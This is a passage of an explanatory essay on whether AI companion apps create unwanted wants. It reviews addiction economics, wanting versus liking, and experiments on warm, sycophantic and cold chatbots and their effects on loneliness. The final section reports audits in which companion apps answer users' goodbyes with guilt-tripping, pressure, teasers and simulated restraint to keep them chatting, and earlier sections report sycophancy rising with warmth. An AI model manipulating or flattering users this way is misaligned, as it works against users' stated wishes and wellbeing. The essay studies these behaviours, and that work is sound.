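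They also doubt that the market will solve the problem by selling people ways to control themselves. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another could profit by selling a drug that relieved the pain. Similarly, Sam could buy an app that blocks the companion after eleven, but the companion's maker would have a reason to make the block easy to get around.

### Use that a cue sets off

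Under present bias, opening the app is still a choice, though one weighted toward immediate reward. Bernheim and Rangel (2004) argue in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* that addicts' use is often a more basic kind of mistake. In their account, past use makes people sensitive to cues in their surroundings, and these cues can trigger use that the person doesn't prefer. Addicts understand this and try to manage it.

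Bernheim and Rangel (2002) describe the mechanism in an earlier paper, *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*. A person can be in a cold mode, in which they consider all the options and consequences, or a hot mode, in which they use the substance regardless of their preferences. The smell of a barbecue turns people's thoughts to food, which is usually a helpful shortcut. With addictive substances, the same kind of shortcut draws attention to the high and away from everything else. The more someone has used the substance in the past, the more likely they are to enter the hot mode.

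Past use can therefore raise demand without making the next use more enjoyable. Suppose Sam, in the cold mode, wants to spend two evenings a week with the companion. At first, cues such as a notification or an empty kitchen trigger the hot mode on one in ten of the other five evenings, which adds half an evening a week on average. After a year of use, cues trigger it on four in ten, which adds two evenings. Sam's use rises from 2.5 evenings a week to 4, although Sam, in the cold mode, still wants two. In Becker and Murphy's model, the same increase would mean that Sam had come to value the evenings more.

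The theory explains some facts that rival theories don't explain well. Addicts sometimes say they are making a mistake even while using, and they often keep using after the pleasure has faded. They are also more likely to resist a craving if someone reminds them of consequences they already know about, which suggests the problem was attention rather than a lack of information. Bernheim and Rangel also have a plausible explanation for why Vietnam veterans who had been addicted to heroin or opium relapsed much less than other young male addicts. Home may have had few of the cues the veterans associated with the drug.

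If this applies to apps, it matters that the supplier can send the cues. A recovering drinker can get away from a bar by going home, but a companion app can send Sam a notification during a break at work. Under this theory, turning off notifications would help Sam more than resolving to be stronger next time.

Taken literally, the hot mode is the least plausible part of the model because it leaves no room for choice, whereas Sam would probably close the app if a colleague rang the doorbell. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, trace this view of addiction as irresistible back more than a century. They cite a drinker who told William James that he could not stop himself from walking in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum, though they note that James may have made him up.

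A more moderate version, in which cues make use more likely than Sam would want, is enough for most of the theory's conclusions, including one about limits. *Quantity Limits on Addictive Goods* (Gao, 2024) models people in the hot mode as using as much as they can get, so a cap reduces the damage. If people dislike being more addicted, a tighter cap makes them better off as long as it still allows the amount they would most enjoy at the time.

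A cap can also increase deliberate use. Gao describes a recovering alcoholic who stays out of bars for fear of losing control, but might start going if bartenders had to stop serving drunk customers. Sam might likewise avoid the companion before a shift for fear of staying up until three, but use it for an hour if it closed at eleven. Sam would use the companion more often and be better off, which is another reason to interpret usage figures carefully.

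### Wanting and liking

Neuroscience offers one explanation for why use can rise while enjoyment falls. In 1993, the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that *wanting*, the drive to seek an experience, and *liking*, the pleasure it gives, have separate mechanisms in the brain. Wanting depends heavily on the chemical dopamine, while liking depends on smaller brain areas where other chemicals, including natural opioids, matter more. In their experiments, rats that had lost almost all their dopamine stopped seeking food, but when researchers put sugar on their tongues, they made the same facial expressions of pleasure as before.

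Robinson and Berridge argue that repeated drug use makes the wanting system more sensitive, so cues set off a stronger urge, while liking stays the same or declines. Because wanting in this sense is an urge and not a judgement, somebody could crave a drug that they no longer enjoy much and don't think is good for them.

If the theory is right, a growing urge to open the app is poor evidence that Sam enjoys it more. Most of what a company records, such as visits and time spent, is closer to a measure of wanting than of liking. But much of the evidence for the theory comes from drugs, which act on the brain more directly than a story about a ship does, so companions may not have the same effect. The theory still gives researchers a reason to measure wanting and liking separately, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues did in their four-week trial with UK adults.

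### Paying people to use their phones less

The best evidence on how these ideas apply to digital products comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), which reports an experiment with about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. The researchers recruited people through Facebook and Instagram ads that didn't mention phone use, and had them install an app that recorded their screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day at the start.

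To test for habit, Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. This group used the apps 56 minutes a day less, or 39%, than those who weren't offered the payment. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the first three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the next three. If past use had no effect on present demand, the difference should have disappeared when the payments ended.

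People gave up more than a third of their social media use for $2.50 an hour. A response that large also counts against the idea that they use it in anything like the hot mode most of the time.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave a tool for setting daily limits on each app to another randomly chosen group, which overlapped with the first. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, and most versions of the tool made people wait before they could extend a limit they had reached. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% set a limit that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group spent an average of 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six apps, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. They were also willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A far-sighted,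 consistent addict would have no reason to pay for a limit, because they could stop without one.

Participants predicted their own use fairly well. Those with neither the payment nor the tool underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day (4%), though they did so repeatedly, even after the researchers reminded them of their recent use. So people seem to foresee most, but not all, of their lapses.

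They also correctly predicted that the effects of the payment would last, but they hardly acted on this. The researchers had told them about the payment three weeks in advance, and people who took habit fully into account would have started cutting down straight away to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut down only about 12% as much as the model predicts for such people. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about habit formation but behave as if they weren't paying attention to it. Gruber and Köszegi's smokers, by contrast, did respond to tax increases before they took effect.

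Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone longer than they intended. The payment also raised an index of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, about as much as a four-week break from Facebook did in an earlier study. The improvement came mainly from better concentration. Neither the payment nor the tool had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

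### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the social media use in their sample. The limit-setting tool reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day in its first three weeks, which is 16% of 153 minutes. They inferred the 31% by working out what would happen if self-control problems disappeared for good and people's habits adjusted.

Their model uses a habit stock like Becker and Murphy's, and they estimate how quickly it fades from the way the effect of the payments shrank from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12. According to these estimates, each minute of regular daily use eventually adds about 0.49 minutes more through habit. The extra use adds to the habit in turn, so the long-run effect of removing self-control problems is:

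24.3 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

This is 31% of 153. So about half of the estimate comes from how people used the limits, and the other half comes from the model of habit.

One of the experiment's results fits badly with the second half. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown over the twelve weeks as people's habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues point this out and suggest that people's motivation to use the limits may have declined, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

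Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The calculation assumes the tool fully cures self-control problems, though people could often extend their limits or opt out. Most of the alternative calculations gave higher figures, and so did adjusting the sample to better resemble American adults. On the other hand, the surveys encouraged people to set limits that matched their stated ideals, and someone might have set one merely out of embarrassment about watching videos. The model also gives no weight to the pull of temptation itself, and Gao asks whether economists should count that as part of a person's wellbeing.

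The figure is about social media in the first months of the pandemic in 2020. It can't be applied to Sam's companion, which differs from a feed in ways that could make self-control easier or harder. A role-play's chapters offer natural places to stop, but the companion can also ask Sam to stay. Researchers could repeat the experiment with companions by paying some users to take three weeks off, offering others a nightly limit, and observing what both groups did afterwards.

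Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) revisited their results in a June policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*. They now say that many people are addicted to social media, and that self-control problems made worse by habit account for about a third of use. But they stress that people differ widely. They estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. In the original survey, 42% were content with how much they used their phones. They also note that short-form video has grown a lot since 2020, which may have changed how addictive the platforms are.

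The paper estimates that overuse of social media costs each person about $4.62 over three weeks, or some $20 billion a year across the United States. It compares this with estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion of value a year. The paper doesn't conclude that social media leaves people worse off overall, and people can use something more than they would like and still be glad to have it.

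The brief also distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. Both keep people on an app longer. A feature is addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. It is engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time. By this test, a better plot for the ship's crew would probably be engaging, while a video that starts by itself at one in the morning might be addictive. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on the distinction to inform policy and litigation. Their call came a few months after a jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found that two platforms were negligently designed.

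### Good habits leave the same traces

An effect that lasts after a payment ends shows that people have formed a habit, but not that the habit is bad. Allcott and colleagues list other studies of temporary interventions with lasting effects, including ones on exercise, hand washing, recycling and voting. Becker and Murphy apply their theory to jogging, religion, music and "other people" as well as cigarettes. They call an addiction harmful if accumulated past use lowers a person's wellbeing or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

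Friendship works much like this. Each conversation gives two people more to refer back to, so the next one is worth more. They come to want each other's company more and would miss it if it stopped. Sam's role-play is similar in that sixty evenings of plot make the sixty-first richer, and an AI companion with long-term memory also stores a record of those evenings.

The next table gives invented values for an evening with the companion and an evening without it, at the start and a year later:

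| | Evening with the companion | Evening without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| After a year, if the habit is harmful | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| After a year, if the habit is beneficial | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In both cases, Sam would now lose 4 units by giving up the companion for an evening, twice as much as at the start, so the usage records would look alike. Even withdrawal wouldn't show which habit Sam has, since people also grieve for friends who move away. But with the harmful habit, Sam's best evening is worse than it was a year ago, and an evening without the companion has become worthless. With the beneficial habit, evenings with and without the companion have both improved, perhaps because the story has given Sam something to think about at work.

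The two cases differ in how the habit stock directly affects Sam's wellbeing. Allcott and colleagues allow this effect to be positive or negative in their model, but they couldn't tell from their data which it is, so they don't fully assess whether people would gain by using social media less. They write that after a longer break, people might find more peace of mind or regret losing touch with friends and family online.

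## What weeks and months of use do to people

Experiments with AI companions are newer and mostly shorter than those with social media. Researchers have assigned people to use or give up chatbots for a few weeks, and have surveyed users over about a year. The trial with UK adults is the most relevant to induced wants, because Kirk and colleagues randomly varied the AI's behaviour and measured how much people liked the AI separately from how much they wanted it.

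### Four weeks with a warm or a cold AI

*Relationship-seeking AI* acts as if it had feelings and a personal stake in the user, and tries to build a bond. Kirk and colleagues varied this behaviour in an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, by building a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity towards a chosen behaviour. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim experiences of its own and show an interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers made five versions, from −1 (most relationship-avoiding) to +1 (most relationship-seeking), with the unaltered model at 0.

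Each of the 2,028 participants was assigned to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half, again chosen at random, discussed personal and emotional topics, and the other half debated British policy. The AI remembered earlier conversations for half of the participants. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

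After every conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the AI was. Once a week, they also rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which was the measure of wanting. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions of the AI with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Rating, from 0 to 100 | Average difference | Change over the four weeks |
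|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.40 | The difference fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.22 (no clear difference) | The difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.34 | Fell with all versions, faster with the relationship-seeking ones |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.04 | Rose with all versions, faster with the relationship-seeking ones |
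| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 | Measured only at the start and end |

With each session, people found the relationship-seeking versions slightly less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones slightly more engaging, so the difference between them shrank. Each change came to less than 4 points over the month. Still, a developer who compared the versions after one conversation, as is typical when training on human ratings, would overestimate how much people keep liking the relationship-seeking ones.

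The result for intentions is good evidence that a companion's manner can create a want. Assignment to each version was random, so differences between participants can't easily explain the result. A single session had no clear effect a month later, which suggests that the want forms only with repeated contact. The topic of conversation mattered at least as much as the AI's manner, since emotional conversations raised the intention by 7.50 points compared with political ones. The trial didn't measure whether participants endorsed their new intentions.

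Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. Both rose for 45.2% of participants and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more but wanted it less, while 23.0% wanted it more but liked it less, the pattern researchers associate with addiction. This last pattern was about 4 percentage points more common among people who talked to a relationship-seeking version than among those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one. It was about 9 points more common among people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking AI than among those who had political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

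People got no measurable benefit beyond the conversation itself. The relationship-seeking versions raised mood at the time by about 2.5 points more than the others did, but this difference faded over the month. The two groups ended with similar scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection, and the estimates were precise enough to make a benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation unlikely.

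People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people who had a single session, the debaters had improved, while the emotional-topics group had not declined. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm, although participants were not randomly assigned to one session or a month of them.

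### The effect of moderate warmth

Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek more AI company all peaked at +0.5. At +1, the AI's displays of emotion and claims to have lived a life seem to have put people off. A company that made its companion as affectionate as possible would therefore overshoot that peak, but one that kept whichever version people liked best would probably end up near it.

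Ordinary chatbots may already be close to it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about +0.28. Even a friendly general-purpose assistant might have something like the trial's strongest effects on Sam.

The warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic. In the researchers' tests, its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of settings than the trial used. Participants may have become attached partly because the AI agreed with them, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of warmth.

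### Sadness as a measure of wanting

Sadness at parting is only a proxy for wanting, since somebody can be sad that a holiday is over without wanting to book another. The sadness rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI, including with the cold versions. Some of it may have been about the end of a paid study that 93% of them said they enjoyed. The sorting into four groups also used only the direction of each person's trend, so the 23.0% includes people whose wanting barely rose.

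Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour. At the end, participants could say goodbye to the AI, which took extra time, or finish immediately for the same pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had had only one session. But the relationship-seeking versions didn't get clearly more farewells on average than the relationship-avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Nearly 16% of those people felt worse about the AI afterwards. People may say goodbye out of politeness or curiosity as well as attachment.

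The trial's schedule also prevented Kirk and colleagues from observing people using the AI more and more, which is the first thing a company would notice. Participants talked to it on weekdays whether or not they felt like it, and couldn't open it at two in the morning. The trial left out the notifications and idle moments that can trigger a habit. A companion on Sam's own phone could have a stronger effect than the one in the trial, or Sam could get bored and delete it in the second week.

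### Relief in the moment, and a stranger's texts

Sam might reply that an evening of escape only has to make the evening better. There is good evidence that a companion can do this. In a week-long experiment for *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues asked people how lonely they felt before and after a daily chat. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and dropped by about 7.6 points. People who only predicted the effect expected a drop of 4.4 points. So people don't seem to turn to companions because they overestimate the relief.

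*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that this relief was greater than the relief from watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about the same as from talking to a human stranger. So on a lonely night, the cargo ship is probably a better choice for Sam than the video feed. Feeling heard seems to explain most of the effect. But De Freitas describes the relief as acute, meaning it recurs with each chat and doesn't build up from one to the next.

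An AI companion does less well when researchers look for lasting change. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) studied 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people know few others nearby. For two weeks, the students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. The University of British Columbia's summary, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely, and that the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

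De Freitas raises two doubts about that trial. One is that it isn't clear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. This is probably the less serious doubt, because memory made almost no difference to liking or wellbeing in the trial by Kirk and colleagues. The other is that the students paired with a person had briefly met them face to face, which could matter a lot. A student may later bump into that person in the library and have lunch with them, and that could do more good than the texts. But this is also a real advantage of people over chatbot characters like the ship's navigator, who can't introduce Sam to anyone.

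The two sets of results are compatible, just as a painkiller can work every time someone takes it and still leave the injury as it was. That counts against the painkiller only if it delays the person from seeing a doctor, and against companions only if they take the place of human contact.

### Two weeks without AI

If AI replaces human contact, people who stop using it should see more of each other. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

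Few of these people were using AI for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Even so, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who stopped using AI for 14 days than among the others. Those who stopped also met people in person more often (0.18) and felt more supported (0.10). They worked about as many hours as the other group, and their mood and general wellbeing didn't clearly change.

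In 18.8% of the written answers, participants described seeking more contact with others, for instance by letting conversations run longer. In 7.7%, they described turning to people for something they would normally have got from AI, such as a recipe. Asking a relative for a recipe also means talking to them, even if ChatGPT's recipe may be better. In about 42% of the answers, participants reported little or no change.

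The effect on loneliness is small, and there are reasons for caution. Zhao and colleagues designed the study to detect effects three times as large. Participants knew how long they had to abstain, which could have influenced their answers. More people finished in the 14-day group (86%) than in the one-day group (74%), perhaps because they could earn $80 instead of about $6. This would skew the comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of each group, though an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results.

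The difference was still there two weeks after the abstinence ended (0.16), among the 442 people who answered a further survey. This is a little puzzling, because the usage records some of them shared showed no clear difference in how much the two groups were using ChatGPT by then. The people who had stopped may have kept up contacts they made or revived during their fortnight without ChatGPT, which would be a beneficial habit in Becker and Murphy's sense.

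An assistant can take the place of human contact without exploiting its users, even if they have no wish to escape. Just by doing what they ask, it can remove a reason to call somebody. This displacement depends on having somebody to call. Most participants presumably had family, friends or colleagues to turn to when they gave up AI, but Sam, awake at four in the morning in a city full of strangers, might just have a worse night without it. The study also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed those who rely on it most.

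### When other people start to seem like hard work

A companion might make people enjoy company less, even if they see others as often as before. This was the worry about Sam finding colleagues slow and tiring after a year with the navigator. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested something close to it in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters every other day with an AI, which was sycophantic for one group, neutral for another and challenging for the third. The fourth group had no AI conversations.

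Participants who used the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those who used the neutral one (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with others as before. They seem to have been less satisfied because they compared other people with the AI. Participants who used the neutral AI felt better understood by the people around them than by the AI, by 0.56 points. This gap was only 0.13 points for those who used the sycophantic AI, and the narrower it was, the less satisfied participants were with human company.

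The companion could also have done this by turning people against their friends, as when it tells Sam that colleagues are only being polite. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for this effect in a separate experiment with 1,099 people and didn't find it. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic AI blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one did. The results fit better with people losing patience. In another of their experiments, people who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them.

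This trial and the one by Zhao and colleagues made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict on whether AI reduces time with other people. Zhao and colleagues compared people who used AI with people who had stopped. Ibrahim and colleagues' result comes from comparing two groups that both used it, so any loss of time with other people that was common to both would cancel out.

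When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles and choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, often because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. A company that followed people's choices would give them the sycophantic AI, which left people slightly less happy with everybody else in the longer trial.

### Why heavier users tend to be lonelier

Surveys regularly find that people who use AI for company are lonelier or less happy than other people, but these findings show little about the AI's effect on them. Suppose that without AI, one group of people would score 60 on a loneliness scale and everyone else would score 30. The lonely group talk to an AI companion every day, and their score falls to 55, while the others don't use one. A survey would find that the users were 25 points lonelier than the non-users, even though the companion had made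 every user less lonely.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, reports a survey of this kind with 1,131 American users of Character.AI. Those who named companionship as their main reason for using it reported lower wellbeing, especially if they used it intensively or told it a lot about themselves. They also had fewer friends and relatives to turn to, so some of them were probably unhappy before they started using the app. Intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing. As with the runners' weekly hours, we can't tell much from how much time people spend unless we also know why they spend it.

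In the OpenAI and MIT trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice, but they didn't randomly assign how heavily people used it. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group that used no AI, so the researchers couldn't rule out holidays or the time of year as the reason for these changes.

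Fang and colleagues' most quoted finding is that people who used the chatbot for longer each day finished lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Average use was only about five minutes a day, with a maximum of 28. The length of use wasn't randomly assigned, and a person having a bad month might well talk for longer. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but this doesn't account for a bad month that began in week two.

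Following people over time makes it easier to see which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. The results depended on how they measured loneliness. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots went on to become lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more didn't predict feeling less connected.

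Even when people grow lonelier after using a companion more, the use may not be the cause. If Sam's closest friend emigrates in March, that alone may lead Sam to talk to the companion more in April and be lonelier by July. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. Folk told 404 Media, a news site, that for this reason he wouldn't call the pattern a "spiral", although he thinks it suggests a feedback loop.

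Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, looked for displacement over a similar period. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. In their model, spending less time with people accounts for most of the link between chatbot involvement and lower wellbeing.

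Displacement would produce this pattern, but the key measurements all come from the second survey. People who had lost touch with friends during the year for some other reason, and had turned to Character.AI to fill the time, would produce the same pattern. Involvement at the first survey had no direct link with wellbeing a year later. It did predict involvement at the second survey, which could mean that use leads to more use or that some people like chatbots more than others do.

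Together with the trials, this evidence makes it fairly safe to say that loneliness leads people to AI. It is plausible that AI also makes people lonelier, but the effect on an average user seems small. The study by Zhao and colleagues is the best support for such an effect.

### Whether heavy use is an addiction

Some evidence counts against calling this addiction, which normally damages a person's life. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) asked 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the games group after one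 and two weeks, but there was no clear difference at the end of the third.

The participants hadn't sought out a companion, though. A researcher who gave beer to a random group of adults for three weeks would find that most of them could easily go without it. The trial is some evidence that a few minutes a day with a companion does most people little harm, but weaker evidence about people who seek one out.

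Many established users can stop. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, 81% of those who finished the 14-day condition used no AI during it. Of the 439 people who answered the second Character.AI survey, 108 had stopped using it. A 2026 review of 12 studies in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* found no proof of a distinct addiction.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a sign of addiction. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used language models to look for such signs in 8,207 interactions with AI companions that people had described on Reddit. Romantic companions were most often associated with using the AI to manage one's mood (38%). Disruption to people's lives was more common with companions acting as a coach (25%) or guardian (19%). This suggests that a companion doesn't have to be romantic to interfere with someone's life. But the signs are interpretations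 of posts, not diagnoses, and a person who uses something to feel better, or misses it when it's gone, isn't necessarily addicted.

Some people may be in trouble despite the lack of proof. The Reddit users Shen and colleagues studied said they wanted to stop their use and couldn't. An average over a general population can easily hide people like them, as it can hide the heaviest users of social media.

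### Who gains and who loses

People who are lonely for an evening but have other company during the week benefit most and risk least, because they get the short-term relief and aren't likely to replace many friends with the AI. Companions designed to support wellbeing may do more than provide short-term relief. De Freitas describes a six-week study in which students who used one became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. He also cites a survey in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. That figure relies on users' own accounts, but even if only a few of them are right, preventing those deaths is a very large benefit to set against small average harms.

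The effect on people with few friends is harder to judge. They have the greatest need, and in the first Character.AI survey they were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and to confide in it. If the chatbot were making up for missing friends, this use should have weakened the link between a small social network and low wellbeing, but Zhang and colleagues found no sign that it did.

A strong wish for company may also make an AI companion seem more helpful. In Guingrich and Graziano's trial, the people who most wanted to connect with others at the start were more likely to see human qualities in Replika. People who saw more human qualities in it were much more likely to say it had improved their relationships, but their scores on a separate social health questionnaire were no better than other people's. Either the questionnaire failed to capture a real improvement, or the people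 most drawn to the companion were the most likely to overrate its help.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 people who already had AI companions into five groups, from those who treated the AI as a useful object to those who felt an intimate bond with it. People with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed little between the groups. Users can therefore sincerely say that a companion meets their need for closeness and still be lonely.

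Other traits seem to raise the risk. At the end of the OpenAI and MIT trial, people with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached were lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, people who had used ChatGPT longest gained most from stopping, while minutes of use per day made no difference to how much they gained. This could be because AI becomes part of more routines over the years, or because early adopters differ in other ways.

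What people do with the AI probably matters as well, but the trials' results conflict. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional conversations increased reliance compared with political debate. Fang and colleagues found that personal topics led to slightly less emotional dependence than a free choice of subject. These comparisons differ, and people who could talk about anything may have chosen subjects they found harder to stop discussing.

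Participants in these trials discussed their feelings, asked for advice or argued about policy. None spent a month on a story like Sam's, about a ship's crew. Yet role-play is common in practice. Among the 237 Character.AI users who shared their chat histories, 68% of sessions contained romantic or intimate role-play. A long story might give people an interest outside themselves, as self-expansion does for gamers, or it might absorb them more deeply than a daily ten-minute talk about their week. A trial could test this by assigning some users to fiction and others to ordinary conversation, and letting them all decide when to stop.

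## How companion apps respond when users try to leave

When Sam types "goodnight, I'm off to bed", nobody has to infer from usage records that Sam wants to leave. Until then, a longer conversation could have suited both Sam and the company. The company may still gain from more minutes, but Sam has just declined them.

Users often say goodbye to a chatbot, which signals to the company that they want to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found a farewell in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellbeing app, and in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones.

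### Saying goodbye to six apps

De Freitas and colleagues then tested how six popular companion apps reply to a goodbye. No real users took part. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each app, and two coders looked for manipulation in the 1,200 replies. They found six tactics:

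| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Implying that leaving hurts the companion | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% |
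| Restraining the user | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% |

The shares for each tactic add up to more than 100% because a reply could use several. On PolyBuzz, 59% of replies were manipulative, compared with 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The average across these five apps was 37.4%. Flourish produced no manipulative replies.

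Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no paid extras, but one app can't establish that the business model explains the result. Among the other five apps, the way each earns money doesn't predict its result well. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertising, yet they had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five. The audit also doesn't show whether the replies came from training that rewards engagement, developers' instructions, or something else.

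The choice of model probably matters. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as companions to simulated users who tried to draw out 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, including manipulation and control. The share of conversations with such behaviour ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. Across all ten models, the share rose from 9.8% after one exchange to 28.1% after seven, so a short audit will miss some failures. The rise doesn't show that models get worse as a conversation goes on, since a longer conversation gives them more chances to fail.

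### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. They randomly chose whether Jessie replied neutrally or with one of five tactics. Participants could then press a button to finish or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
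|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Leaving hurts Jessie | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Restraint | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Something more to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper reports that manipulative farewells increase engagement by up to 14 times, but the baseline is very low because almost nobody kept talking after a neutral goodbye. The most effective tactic added about 80 seconds. Some of the extra messages it produced were unavoidable, since people had to reply to find out what the companion had to say.

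Participants then rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why they stayed after the hint. With all five tactics, anger was linked to writing more but not to staying longer, which is consistent with people telling Jessie off and then leaving. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra engagement. In a second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity but not enjoyment, and it worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. A company would therefore be wrong to take the extra messages as a sign of enjoyment.

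Some people also kept talking out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative reply. Participants answered politely in 43% of them and repeated that they were leaving in 75%. After Jessie "grabbed" one person by the arm, that person offered to talk again after eight that evening.

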